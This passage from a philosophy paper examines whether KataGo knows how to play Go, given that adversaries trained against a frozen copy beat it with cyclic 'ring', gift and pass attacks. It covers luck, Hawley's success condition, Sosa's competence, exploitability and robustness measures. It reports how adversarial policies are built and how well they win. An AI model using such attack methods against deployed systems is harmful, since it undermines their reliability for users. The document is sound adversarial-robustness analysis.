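Publication makes no difference on this account. Carter and Pritchard say that two people with equal ability, in the same *actual* circumstances, achieve as much as each other even if one was in greater danger of failing. The old network's identical wins in 2022 and 2023 would fit this description. Carter and Pritchard add that hitting a target in gusty conditions is a different task, which requires different abilities. In the same way, beating players who use the ring attack may require an ability that KataGo lacks and does not need in other games.

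### Carter's objection

In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter criticises the premise that achievements are compatible with environmental luck. He is arguing against Pritchard's theory of factual knowledge, anti-luck virtue epistemology, which sets two separate requirements for knowledge. The belief must not be true merely by luck, and the person must have reached the truth through their own cognitive ability.

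Pritchard needs to show that neither safety nor ability guarantees the other. Safety without ability is easy to illustrate. If an implanted thermometer always gives a man correct beliefs about the temperature, his beliefs are safe but do not come from any ability of his. Pritchard also needs a success that is due to ability but unsafe. One of his examples is Archie, who picks a target at random and hits it with a skilful shot. Unknown to Archie, force fields protect all the other targets and would have stopped his arrow.

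Carter replies that two facts could count as Archie's success. One is that Archie hit the target, and Carter grants that Archie's skill deserves most of the credit for this. The other is that the shot he fired was successful. Carter denies that his skill deserves most of the credit for that, because Archie could have fired just as well and would probably have hit a force field.

Carter supports this with the example of a golfer, Phil, who hits the ball into the hole from 300 yards. Phil's skill explains why the ball landed near the flag, but not why it went in, since an equally good shot from that distance nearly always stops somewhere else. Carter draws a general principle from such cases. If we hold fixed everything that a person's abilities contributed, and the attempt still fails in most nearby possibilities, then its success is not primarily to the credit of those abilities.

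Carter thinks the second fact, the success of the shot, is the one that matters for theories of knowledge. It does no harm if a person is lucky to have a belief at all, like the bank teller who glimpsed the robber's face, so long as it is not luck that the belief is *true*. Carter argues that what must not depend on luck should be the same as what must depend on ability. If so, Archie's shot is not an achievement in the relevant sense, and Pritchard can no longer use it as his example.

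This is a good objection to Pritchard's argument about factual knowledge, but a weaker objection to crediting KataGo with its wins. Under Carter's principle, we withhold credit only if *most* nearby attempts fail. Most of Archie's would, because only one of his targets was unprotected. Most of KataGo's did not in October 2022, and for its later games the condition is met only where most of the people it could easily have faced would have used the attack.

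Suppose this did happen, and KataGo then beat the one remaining player who had not heard of rings. The win would be an achievement on Carter and Pritchard's account, but perhaps not on Carter's principle. Much would depend on what KataGo was attempting. If the task was to beat *this* opponent, we should keep the opponent fixed, and KataGo would win nearly every time. But we should vary the opponent if the task was to beat whoever turned up, and then KataGo would usually lose. Archie's case has the same ambiguity, because his shot would nearly always succeed if we kept the target fixed.

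Even if Carter is right about this imaginary win, KataGo may still have know-how. Under Carter and Pritchard's first claim, success because of ability is enough for know-how, but not every success has to be of this kind. Their second claim, however, requires a person with know-how to be in a position to succeed through ability. If Carter's principle determines what that means, KataGo could again lose know-how when its opponents learned something. This is a reason not to apply the principle to know-how, whatever its merits for factual knowledge.

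### Lucky wins and missing knowledge

Some of KataGo's wins are lucky. In four games that Pelrine found, for example, KataGo made a mistake that should have lost it the game, but the adversary missed its chance to capture the ring. These wins resemble the archer's shot that a second gust blows back onto the target. The final score can hide such luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary tends either to capture a large group or to give up almost everything in a failed attempt, so KataGo may win by a huge margin after nearly losing.

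A win against someone like Pelrine would also be lucky, in a different way, if he knew the attack but chose not to use it. KataGo would have earned the win by its play, but it could very easily have lost.

These games are unusual and do not cast doubt on the rest. The more serious charge against KataGo concerns its losses, which have little to do with luck. The old network judged rings just as badly in October 2022, when hardly anyone could have exploited the weakness, as it did after publication. It lacks the ability to handle certain positions, which in a human player we would call ignorance.

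## Does knowing how require reliable success?

Not all ignorance counts against know-how. A cook who doesn't know how to boil an egg on top of a mountain may still know how to boil an egg. KataGo's trouble with rings counts against its knowing how to play Go only if knowing how to play requires being able to deal with them.

Katherine Hawley offered a way to decide such questions in *Success and Knowledge-How* (2003). She proposed that people know how to do something only if they would succeed if they tried in normal circumstances. In *From Yuri Cath*, a tribute to Hawley, Cath recalls that she deliberately took no side between intellectualists and anti-intellectualists, and that both eventually used her analysis to improve their theories.

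Hawley's condition requires a kind of counterfactual robustness, meaning that the person would succeed across a stated range of circumstances that could have arisen. This differs from safety, which concerns how easily an actual success could have been a failure, because a person can meet Hawley's condition without ever having succeeded.

### Success in which circumstances?

In *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, Williams (2008) defends Hawley's proposal with examples. Stella has never tried to change a car wheel, but she knows how to because she would succeed if she tried. Seth, a champion cyclist, has just lost a leg. He can no longer ride, but he would ride as well as ever if he had both legs, and this is what people have in mind when they say he still knows how. If six months in bed then ruined his coordination, so that he would fall off even with two legs, he would have lost the know-how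 too.

Williams builds the circumstances into what the person knows. If someone knows how to do a thing in circumstances C, they would succeed if they tried to do it in C. They can have this knowledge without being in C. A cyclist wearing a blindfold still knows how to ride, since she could take it off and ride, but she may not know how to ride blindfolded.

Hawley's condition therefore avoids the awkward result that the old KataGo network lost its know-how when other people learned about the cyclic attack. The network would still beat and lose to the same kinds of player as in October 2022. Publishing the attack changed only which kinds it was likely to meet.

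When we ask simply whether KataGo knows how to play Go, the relevant circumstances are less clear. Williams follows Hawley in saying that the conversational context usually determines them. "Playing chess" covers a family of tasks. With small children, making legal moves may be enough, but in a chess club people also expect forks, pins and sacrifices. Falling off a penny-farthing does not normally count against someone's knowing how to ride a bicycle. Speakers can also make unusual circumstances relevant, for instance by asking whether a climber on Everest knows how to tie a bowline in mittens.

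Even in the right circumstances, people with know-how sometimes fail. *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (Ludușan 2020) compares two ways Hawley considered to allow for this. One is to describe the circumstances so narrowly that success in them is guaranteed. For example, a baker might know how to make delicious bread when she has the ingredients and is concentrating, and the oven does not break down halfway through. The other is to require only that the person would usually succeed.

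Ludușan prefers the second option because the first leaves no room for mistakes, which even experts make. The first option could also make know-how far too easy to attain. If KataGo needed to succeed only in circumstances in which KataGo succeeds, it would pass however badly it played. Hawley avoids this by defining the relevant circumstances as those in which a competent performer would succeed. She suggests that competent performers might also determine how often counts as "usually". This is less favourable to KataGo, because competent amateurs can save the ring.

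### Success without know-how

Hawley did not think success in the right circumstances was enough for know-how. In one of her examples, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking annoys him. In fact, Joe can't stand the way she taps her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She would annoy him every time she tried, but she does not seem to know how to annoy him.

In another example, someone bakes a cake by mixing whatever ingredients are nearest, which happen to be milk, butter, eggs and flour. She would succeed if she tried in those circumstances, but it is only luck that the nearest things were not red wine and pickled onions.

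Hawley therefore added a second condition, which she called warrant. Just as a true belief needs justification to be knowledge, success in the relevant circumstances needs warrant to be know-how. She did not settle what warrant is. Williams proposes that the person must usually succeed *because* they have a reliable method, and must be justified in thinking the method will work. Reaching for the nearest ingredients, for example, is not a reliable method of making a cake. Having a reliable method is not enough, since a woman might have her mother's excellent recipe but ignore it whenever she bakes.

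In 2009, John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright asked members of the public about a similar case. Irina, a novice figure skater, is mistaken about which movements make up a jump called the Salchow. She also has a neurological abnormality, unknown to her, that alters both how she moves and how her movements feel to her. Her mistake and the abnormality cancel out, so she lands a Salchow whenever she tries. The vast majority of participants said that Irina was able to do the jump but did not know how to do it.

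Their answers seem to show that reliable ability is not enough for know-how. However, the story leaves it unclear whether Irina realises that she can reliably land the jump. When later experimenters cleared this up, people's answers changed radically. It would also be much less odd to say that a skater knows how to do the jump if she has noticed that a strange method works for her than if she has no idea what she is doing.

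The very early KataGo network whose needless defensive moves happened to save its large groups was lucky in something like the way Irina was. Even if it had survived every attack this way, it would not have known how to defend a ring, because it was not responding to the danger. A network trained to beat the cyclic adversary could also succeed without knowing how to defend a ring, if it had only become more cautious.

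KataGo's ordinary wins are not like this. It wins them by a method that evaluates most groups correctly, and no second error has to cancel the first. So if Hawley's account counts against KataGo, it will be because KataGo does not succeed reliably enough, and not because its successes lack warrant. (Whether a program can be justified in thinking anything, as Williams requires, is a question that a flawless program would face too.)

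### Know-how without success

Some philosophers deny that know-how requires success at all. Their favourite example is Pat, who has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years. His students have won medals in international competitions, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Intellectualists can easily say that Pat knows how to do them, since he knows all the relevant facts.

Bengson, Moffett and Wright gave this story to 190 people. According to Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, 81 per cent credited Pat with knowing how to do the stunts while denying that he could do them. If these respondents are right, KataGo's failures would not prove that it lacks know-how.

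Barker replies that "Pat knows how to perform the stunt" can mean either that Pat knows how *one* could perform it or that he knows how *he himself* could. The first reading is true and explains why people send their children to Pat. But Stanley and Williamson designed their theory for the second reading, on which the sentence is doubtful.

To see why, we need to ask what stops Pat from doing the stunts. If his skis are broken, he still has the ability and lacks only the equipment. If he has severe arthritis, it is hard to see what way of doing the stunts he could know to be a way for *him*. At most he knows how he could do them if he were healthy. Barker concludes that intellectualists should accept that know-how requires ability. Cath reports a similar reply from Stanley, who says the instructor knows how he *ought* to do the trick but not how he *could*.

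This is a plausible reading of the survey, but the survey did not test it, because participants could not say that Pat knew how in one sense but not in another. To find out whether Barker is right, researchers would have to ask separately whether Pat knows how people do the stunts and whether he knows how to do them himself.

Other cases are easier to reconcile with Hawley's condition. Cath describes a cook who still knows how to make Christmas pudding after an explosion has destroyed the world's sugar, and a master pianist who still knows how to play after losing her arms. Both would succeed in normal circumstances, where the cook has sugar and the pianist has her arms.

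An example from Bengson and Moffett is harder to explain by appeal to normal conditions. Louis knows a procedure for calculating any digit of π, but he could use it to find the 10⁴⁶th digit only if he were superhuman, which is not a normal condition. Ludușan answers that know-how requires success only at tasks that people could achieve in normal conditions. We say that Louis can find the digits of π because he can find them for reasonable positions in the sequence.

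Under a similar limit, Go players don't have to play perfectly to know how to play, since neither people nor programs can. The limit doesn't apply to saving a ring, because even amateurs can do that.

In any case, the ski instructor example does little to support the claim that KataGo knows how to play Go. In an earlier paper, Bengson and Moffett noted that a person might know how to dunk a basketball without being able to, but that knowing how to find the next whole number seems to require being able to find it. Go is more like counting than basketball in this respect. Pat, the ski instructor, can tell which movements would be right even though he can't make them. In Go, working out the right move is almost the whole task, since anyone can put a stone on the board. When KataGo fails to save a ring, it has chosen the wrong move, usually while estimating that it is almost certain to win.

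### The argument against KataGo

Hawley's condition gives us a simple argument against KataGo's know-how:

1. A player knows how to play Go well only if it would usually succeed, if it tried, in normal conditions.
2. Facing a weak opponent who makes legal moves is a normal condition for playing Go.
3. KataGo fails against some weak opponents who make only legal moves.
4. So KataGo does not know how to play Go well.

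The argument is about knowing how to play well because merely knowing how to play is a low standard. Ryle's boy meets it when he normally makes permitted moves and avoids forbidden ones, and KataGo easily does that.

Success is better measured by whether a player finds the moves a competent player would find in the same position than by whether the player wins. Someone can play well and lose to a better player, as Shin Jin-seo did in his first game against KataGo. KataGo still fails by this measure when it loses to the cyclic attack, because it misses simple moves that would save the ring.

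The third premise is true of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, which nearly always lost to an adversary of beginner's strength. (The newest networks may do better.)

However, the conclusion does not follow if "usually" means "in most games played under normal conditions". Suppose ring attacks are normal but only one opponent in a thousand uses them. KataGo would then usually succeed in normal conditions even if it lost every game against a ring attack, so the three premises would be true but the conclusion could still be false.

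To make the argument valid, we have to strengthen its first premise to the claim that a player who knows how to play well would usually succeed in *each kind* of normal condition, not just in most games overall.

The stronger premise is reasonable for some skills. A pilot who lands perfectly on every ordinary flight but does not know what to do when an engine fails will succeed nearly every time, because engines rarely fail. An airline would still say that she does not fully know how to fly the aircraft, because handling an engine failure is part of the job.

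But the premise becomes absurd if we can divide conditions into kinds however we like. We could group all the positions a Go champion misjudges into one kind, and the champion would fail in that kind. We could do the same for every player, so nobody would know how to play well. We need a principled way to decide which kinds count.

Hawley's appeal to competent performers provides a test. A kind of position counts against a player if competent players recognise it as a single sort of problem and normally solve it. Rings pass if Tseng and colleagues are right that amateurs would treat every version of the cyclic attack as the same problem. An arbitrary collection of one champion's mistakes does not pass, because they have nothing in common except who made them.

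With this restriction, the first premise is plausible but not obvious. Someone could argue that a player with one large gap knows how to play well on the whole, just as a doctor may know how to practise medicine despite being very bad at treating one common complaint. The doctor's colleagues would probably say that she knows how to treat most patients but not these. They would care whether the gap was in something basic, and keeping large groups from running out of liberties is about as basic as anything in Go.

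### Is an opponent who looks for weaknesses normal?

KataGo's defenders can also deny that it was playing under normal conditions. The adversary had trained against the same network it was going to play, and no human champion has ever faced an opponent who could practise against an exact copy of them.

Human players have not faced the kind of search that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. If we could freeze a human champion and play millions of games against the copy, we might find strange weaknesses there too. Nobody knows whether human players have blind spots that a beginner could learn to exploit, so it would be unfair to assume that every champion would survive such a search.

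But the conditions in which a player has to choose a move are the position on the board, the rules and the time available, not the way somebody discovered a weakness. KataGo would have misjudged the same ring if a beginner had reached it by accident. Pelrine, who played without a computer's help, knew a plan, as a chess player may know an opening that gives a particular opponent trouble.

An opponent's intention to exploit a weakness does not make a game abnormal either. Normal conditions for baking include a working oven because repairing ovens is not part of baking. But a player has to overcome an opponent's attempts to win. Professionals study one another's games for weaknesses before a match. A goalkeeper who could stop shots only from strikers who did not aim for the corners would not know how to keep goal, even if the local strikers rarely thought of aiming there.

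Knowing how to play doesn't require coping with everything an opponent might do. An opponent who shouts or knocks the board is interfering with the game, and a bad move made while someone is shouting is weak evidence about a player's know-how. The natural test for interference is whether the opponent broke the rules. The adversary and Pelrine both won with ordinary legal moves, and nothing prevented KataGo from answering them.

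The pass attack is a more doubtful case, because it depends on a scoring convention that human players could reasonably call abnormal. The cyclic attack captures a group, and the capture counts under any normal scoring rules.

Rare conditions can still be part of a task, as the pilot's engine failure is. KataGo's defenders therefore can't show that rings are abnormal just by pointing out how rare they are in natural games. The test is whether people expect a competent performer to deal with the condition when it occurs. They expect a Go player to notice that a large group is about to die, whereas they don't expect a cyclist to manage a penny-farthing.

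How much this matters depends on the conversation. A student who asks whether KataGo knows how to play well enough to review her games is asking about the positions that come up in them, and the answer is plainly yes. Someone about to bet on KataGo against any opponent needs it to handle hostile play as well. Go is usually played in competition, so an unqualified question about whether a player knows how to play well is closer to the bettor's question. On that understanding, an opponent who looks for weaknesses is a normal part of the task.

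### Seat, shape and situation

If KataGo fails in normal conditions, it might lack the ability to succeed, or it might have the ability but something stops it from showing. The philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of competence helps to separate these possibilities. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) summarises its three parts. The seat is the underlying skill, a set of dispositions to perform well. The shape is the person's physical and mental condition at the time. The situation is the surroundings, which must present no obvious obstacle to acting normally.

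Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. A good driver who is asleep still has the seat, which is her underlying skill, but she is not in the right shape to drive. If she is awake but on black ice, she has the seat and the shape but is in the wrong situation. Sosa calls the seat alone the innermost competence, and the seat and shape together the inner competence. Failure shows that the driver lacks the skill only if her shape and situation were good enough.

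KataGo's seat would be its trained network and its search method. The closest thing to its shape is how much it can search before each move. KataGo without search is perhaps like a player who has to move instantly, so losing in that condition would not prove much. But KataGo also lost most of its games to the attack when it searched with ten million visits, which seems to count as good shape if anything does.

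KataGo's situation was also good. It had the whole board and the rules as input, and a legal move would have saved the ring. The only unusual thing was the position itself, which was the problem KataGo had to solve.

Sosa also gives an example of a skill learned in one setting and used in another. Simone, a trainee pilot, wakes up in a cockpit and cannot tell whether it is real or a simulator. She happens to be in a real plane, and she hits her targets. Carter and Shepherd think that her shots are surely well controlled. They consider the objection that her skill belongs only to the simulator, and reply that pilots who train in virtual reality reliably transfer their skills to real aircraft.

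KataGo learned in a kind of simulator too, since it trained only against copies of itself. Much of its skill transferred to games against people and other programs, but not against opponents who build large rings. Its losses to these opponents suggest that the fault is in the seat of KataGo's competence, because the network never acquired a skill that its training did not reward.

### A hidden ability or a missing one

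A glass wrapped in thick packing will not break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. The packing masks its fragility. A mask is an outside interference that stops an ability or disposition from showing without removing it. To find out whether something is a mask, we can take it away and repeat the test. If we unwrap the glass and drop it again, it breaks.

Some opponents do seem to mask a program's abilities. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied simulated humanoid robots in simple physical games, including one in which a runner has to cross a finishing line while an opponent tries to block its way. They trained an adversary against a runner that was no longer being trained itself, much as Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo. The adversary learned to lie on the ground in a contorted heap instead of blocking, and the runner fell over.

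The researchers then hid the opponent's movements from the runner by replacing that part of its input with fixed values. The runner now did far better against the adversary, although it did worse against ordinary opponents because it could not see their movements either. It could evidently still run. In the original games, the sight of the adversary's strange movements had disrupted its running, and in that respect the adversary masked an ability.

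Even here, the runner lacked an ability that the game requires. It was supposed to watch its opponent while staying on its feet, and it could not do both when the opponent behaved strangely. The experiment shows that its ability to *run* was masked, but not that it had a hidden ability to run while watching the opponent.

KataGo's case is different because there is no separate ability to uncover by hiding the attack. If we hid the opponent's stones, KataGo could not play Go at all. If we break the ring, KataGo usually evaluates the position correctly, but we have changed the problem it has to solve. Similarly, a child who can add numbers only when there is nothing to carry will do better if we remove the carrying, but that does not show that carrying masks her ability to add.

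An obstacle might also lie inside the network, with one part representing the ring's liberties correctly and another overriding the result. KataGo would then have more of the relevant ability than its play suggests, though the obstacle would not be a mask in the sense used here, because it would come from within. If researchers could switch off the interfering part and KataGo then defended rings of every shape, that would be good evidence for a hidden ability. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test, and the retraining results suggest that the ability is missing.

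Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people with machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, uses the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A person who understands English grammar may still get lost in a very long sentence because their memory is limited. Firestone warns that machines can also fail, and people can succeed, for incidental reasons. For example, the changes to a picture that fool a program may be too faint for people to see, so people who aren't fooled don't necessarily understand the picture better.

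The comparison between KataGo and amateurs is fairly safe from this objection. Both can see every stone, and KataGo examines far more continuations than any person could. One possible incidental limit is that information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo might have the right method for counting liberties but run out of layers when a group is very large, like a speaker who runs out of memory. Wu's edited positions are evidence against this explanation, because breaking the ring corrected the misjudgement even though the group stayed almost as large.

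Competence in this sense also seems to require some grasp of the task. In *Know-how as Competence*, Löwenstein develops Ryle's view by describing know-how as a complex ability to do an activity well, guided by an understanding of what doing it well takes. If a Go program can have such understanding, keeping track of liberties should be a central part of it. On this view, KataGo's failures with rings are worse than an equal number of scattered blunders, because they suggest that its play rests on a faulty grasp of when a group is safe.

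Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply an idea close to Hawley's to machines in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", where trying doesn't require intentions. Their main examples are large language models, where it is often hard to tell inability from a failure to try. A model may answer a question badly because the prompt led it to do something else, such as continue a conversation between two people who don't know the answer.

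It is much easier to say when KataGo is trying. Its search favours moves that lead to a higher estimated chance of winning, even in games it loses. A person might lose a ring because they were bored or being kind to a beginner, but these reasons don't apply to KataGo. So if it repeatedly fails to save a ring while its search is working normally, Harding and Sharadin's account implies that it lacks the capability to save that kind of ring.

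On this account, whether KataGo has the capability to play Go well depends on what reliable success at Go includes, which the word "reliably" leaves as unclear as Hawley's "usually" did. KataGo qualifies if reliable success means success in nearly all the games people ordinarily play, but the networks that researchers have tested do not if it also means success against each kind of legal attack that competent players can counter.

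## Average success, worst-case success and exploitability

A player could be reliable against the opponents it usually meets or against any opponent. Game theory has exact measures of both kinds of reliability. Let w(π, o) be the probability that policy π beats opponent o in a single game. Assume the players choose colours at random and White's bonus includes half a point, so there are no draws.

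### Success against a mix of opponents

Suppose that a player meets opponent o with probability D(o). Its expected success is its average chance of winning, weighted by how often it meets each opponent:

E(π, D) = Σ D(o) · w(π, o).

As an illustration, assume that KataGo wins 99 per cent of its ordinary games. Assume also that in a proportion *a* of its games it faces someone who uses the cyclic attack as well as the adversary does. The 99 per cent is invented, but the success rate against attackers comes from the match in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, won only 2.7 per cent of its games. KataGo's expected success is then

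0.99(1 − a) + 0.027a = 0.99 − 0.963a.

| Share of games against an attacker | KataGo's overall success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 50.9% |

If "reliable" means winning more than half the time, KataGo is reliable until attackers make up about 51 per cent of its opponents. If it means winning 95 per cent of the time, KataGo becomes unreliable once attackers make up slightly more than 4 per cent. KataGo plays in exactly the same way whatever the share of attackers. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that results in practice depend directly on the assumed population of other players.

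An average also doesn't show how a player's losses are distributed. A player who wins 89.4 per cent of games against every opponent has the same expected success as KataGo in the second row. But KataGo wins nearly all its games against most opponents and loses nearly all its games against the rest, so only KataGo has a weakness that an opponent can exploit at will.

### The worst possible opponent

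A player's worst-case success is its chance of winning against the opponent who does best against it:

W(π) = min w(π, o), taken over all possible opponents o.

Game theorists call such an opponent a best response to π. To judge whether a worst-case result is poor, we compare it with the value of the game, v, which is the highest worst-case success that any player can achieve.

In Go, v is 0.5. Both players see the whole board, and the superko rule prevents endless repetition, so without draws one colour must have a strategy that wins whatever the other side does. A perfect player always wins with that colour but loses with the other against another perfect player. Since the players draw lots for colours, a perfect player can guarantee winning half the time.

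Exploitability is how much better than the value of the game the best possible opponent does against a fixed policy. In terms of the policy's own chances, this is

X(π) = v − W(π).

Exploitability runs from 0 for a perfect player to 0.5 for a player whom some opponent always beats. KataGo's win rate of 2.7 per cent puts its exploitability at 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473 at least, since a better adversary might win more often. The sample of 1,000 games also leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. Timbers and colleagues score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so on their scale the same result would be 0.946 out of a possible 1.

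The same calculation gives at least 0.22 for KataGo with ten million visits. For the May 2024 network, it gives at least 0.25 with 4,096 visits and at least 0.06 with 65,536. These figures do not show that the later network is less exploitable than the one from 2022, because there may be an opponent that would beat it every time but that nobody has found yet.

### Searching for a best response

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some games, and have done so for policies in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, too many for an exact calculation.

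Timbers and colleagues instead train a program, the attacker, to approximate the best response. They freeze the policy they want to test, so its moves become part of the environment and the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem. The attacker looks ahead by tree search, using the frozen policy to generate the opponent's replies, much as the adversary of Wang and colleagues does. The attacker can't do better than a true best response, so its results give a lower bound on exploitability.

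Timbers and colleagues tested how close their method comes to the true exploitability by using it on weak policies whose exploitability they could calculate or estimate. Against players who choose moves at random, it achieved at least 95 per cent of the possible reward in most games. In limit hold'em, a random player's exact exploitability, added up over both seats, is 8,800 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. Their attacker reached 7,960, and an older method designed for poker reached only 5,690. Measured exploitability can therefore be well below the true value, even for a player who moves at random.

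According to Wang and colleagues, the method also beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go, winning 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits. AlphaZero's exploitability was therefore at least 0.40 in the first setting and 0.15 in the second. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as one of the top 200 professionals, and possibly better than any human. So KataGo is not the only strong Go program that loses to an opponent trained against it. But we cannot tell from the win rate alone whether the attacker is a weak player with a trick or a stronger player.

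### Why the worst case is too strict

If know-how required low exploitability, no human would know how to play Go. Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo. A perfect player would be at least as strong as KataGo and would beat every human almost every time, so even a world champion's worst-case success is close to zero.

The measure is cruder still for players who always choose the same move in the same position, because their exploitability can only be 0 or 0.5. Suppose Black can always win with perfect play, and one such player plays Black perfectly except for a single losing mistake at the end of a bizarre sequence of moves. An opponent who memorises the sequence can win every game as White. If the opponent also plays Black perfectly, the player's exploitability is 0.5, the same as a complete beginner's.

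Restricting the worst case to weak opponents doesn't solve the problem, because a beginner who plays terribly in every other game could have memorised the one winning sequence as White. In practice, the nearly perfect player is protected because nobody could find the sequence without an enormous search.

Wang and colleagues knew from the start that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. They expected self-play to have already removed the easy ones. They therefore looked for an attacker that took little compute to train and was weak in ordinary play. Low compute alone would not have been enough, because someone might invent a more efficient training method and produce a better player than KataGo in a fraction of the time. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack.

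KataGo and a human champion are both exploitable, since a perfect player could beat either. But KataGo also loses to a player of beginner's strength who uses the right strategy. Finding that strategy took far less computing than training KataGo, and it is a general plan that people can learn rather than a memorised sequence. No one knows of a comparable plan against a human champion, although no one has been able to search for one in the same way.

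### Do cheap weaknesses disappear with skill?

There was some reason to expect that very strong players would not have such weaknesses. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share a structure, which they picture as a spinning top made up of the possible strategies, with stronger ones higher up. The top's width at each height represents the number of circles like the one that the adversary, KataGo and human players form. The top is wide in the middle, where different styles counter one another, and narrows towards perfect play. If so, the best players should rarely lose to much weaker ones, and average success should be a good guide to how a player copes with hostile opponents.

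As part of its case, "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain extremely long circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof for Go, each player first places stones only in their own half of the board, using the order of the moves to encode an identifying number. Each then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a circle. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible numbers, so Go contains a circle of at least that many strategies. Nobody would play such absurd strategies. The proof shows that the spinning top is very wide in the middle, but it does not show that the top narrows.

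Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by creating about 1,000 players for each of several games. They varied how deeply standard search programs looked ahead, and included some players that tried to lose. The results had the predicted shape. But the Go results they discuss come from a 3-by-3 board, which is too small for a large ring of stones with fighting inside and outside it.

The cyclic attack fits their simplest model badly. In that model, strategies form layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. Strategies that beat one another in a circle must therefore share a layer, so KataGo, professionals, amateurs and the adversary would all have to be in the same one.

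Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies by a looser method, since they don't claim that real games have such neat layers. Their method uses the Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies against which no other strategy does better than break even. The strategies in the equilibrium form the top group, and repeating the calculation on the rest gives each lower group. If these four were the only players and the usual winner of each pairing always won, the adversary would beat KataGo, KataGo would beat the professional, and the professional would beat the adversary, as in rock, paper, scissors. The equilibrium would mix these three equally. The amateur would beat only the adversary, and would fall into the second group, below the adversary.

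Even so, KataGo's losses don't refute the hypothesis, which is about strategies close to perfect play. KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest. Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that circles may cause more trouble for training algorithms than for people, citing OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 in which human players found exploitable weaknesses. But KataGo's losses do show that a program can get superhuman results and still have weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

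Evidence from other games is mixed. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that Hex and Connect Four fit the spinning top. But in a collection of StarCraft II programs, stronger strategies tended to be involved in more cycles. Tseng and colleagues mention a 2024 Go network that combines convolution with a transformer. It beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and did better on a set of ring positions, though it still misjudged some. Ordinary strength and robustness can therefore improve together, but one does not guarantee the other.

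### Blunders that a human would avoid

Since no program can be unbeatable, Tseng and colleagues define three more modest standards of robustness for Go programs. They did not intend these as accounts of know-how, but each is more exact than the word "reliable".

A program is called human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not step in and do much better. More precisely, an all-knowing observer chooses some moments in the program's games and asks the person to decide for the program. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Because the observer picks the moments, the person doesn't have to predict when the program will go wrong, but must still find the better moves by looking at the position, without hindsight.

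The word "intentionally" excludes accidental protection, such as a beginner's habit of wasting moves on stones that are already dead, and "consistently" excludes lucky guesses. In Go, a substantially better result most simply means a win instead of a loss.

The standard also applies only to a stated environment, which in Go means a set of possible opponents. Without this restriction, no program could pass, because an overwhelmingly strong opponent could resign whenever it detected that a human had taken over. Against that opponent, the human would always do better than the program.

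None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues studied is human-robust if the opponents include every adversary that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing. An amateur could save the rings and would not offer the two stones that the gift attack needs.

Of the three standards, this one is the closest to a plausible condition on know-how. Like Hawley's account, it compares a player with competent performers and doesn't require perfect play. But it is too strict as it stands. If a champion overlooks a simple capture once in a thousand games, an all-knowing observer could have an amateur take over for exactly that move and save the game, so the champion would fail the standard because of a single lapse. Restricting the standard to recognisable kinds of position, as Hawley's condition also required, would let the champion pass but not KataGo.

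The standard also depends on which opponents it includes, which raises the dispute about normal conditions again. If it included only the opponents KataGo was likely to face in October 2022, KataGo would seldom have needed a human's help. We could reduce this dependence by testing positions instead of opponents. The program would be given many ring positions that can arise in legal play, and its moves would be compared with those of competent amateurs. The result would not depend on how many people know the attack.

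### The cost of an attack

A program's training-compute robustness at level p is the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats it in at least a proportion 1 − p of games, while using no more computing per move than the program does. Researchers can only find upper limits, because an attack that needs less computing may exist. At the 50 per cent level, the computing used to train the program itself is always an upper limit, since a copy of the program would win half the games. If attackers can copy the program's weights, they need no computing for training.

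The table shows some of Tseng and colleagues' results. The compute figures include training any earlier network that the attacker started from.

| Program under attack (visits) | Attacker | Training cost compared with the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (4,096) | Original cyclic adversary | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (512) | Gift adversary | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (4,096) | Larger-ring adversary | 9% | 75% |
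| KataGo after nine rounds of defence (4,096) | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence (4,096) | KataGo, 2022, with the same visits | 77% | 66% |
| Vision transformer (65,536) | Refitted cyclic adversary | 467% | 78% |

(The first cost is lower than the 14 per cent that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training KataGo higher.)

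The last two rows show why the amount of compute an attack needs is a poor condition on know-how. The nine rounds of defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, so the 2022 network beats the defended version in about two games out of three. At the 50 per cent level, this counts as a successful attack using 77 per cent of the compute, although the 2022 network uses no trick and is simply the better player.

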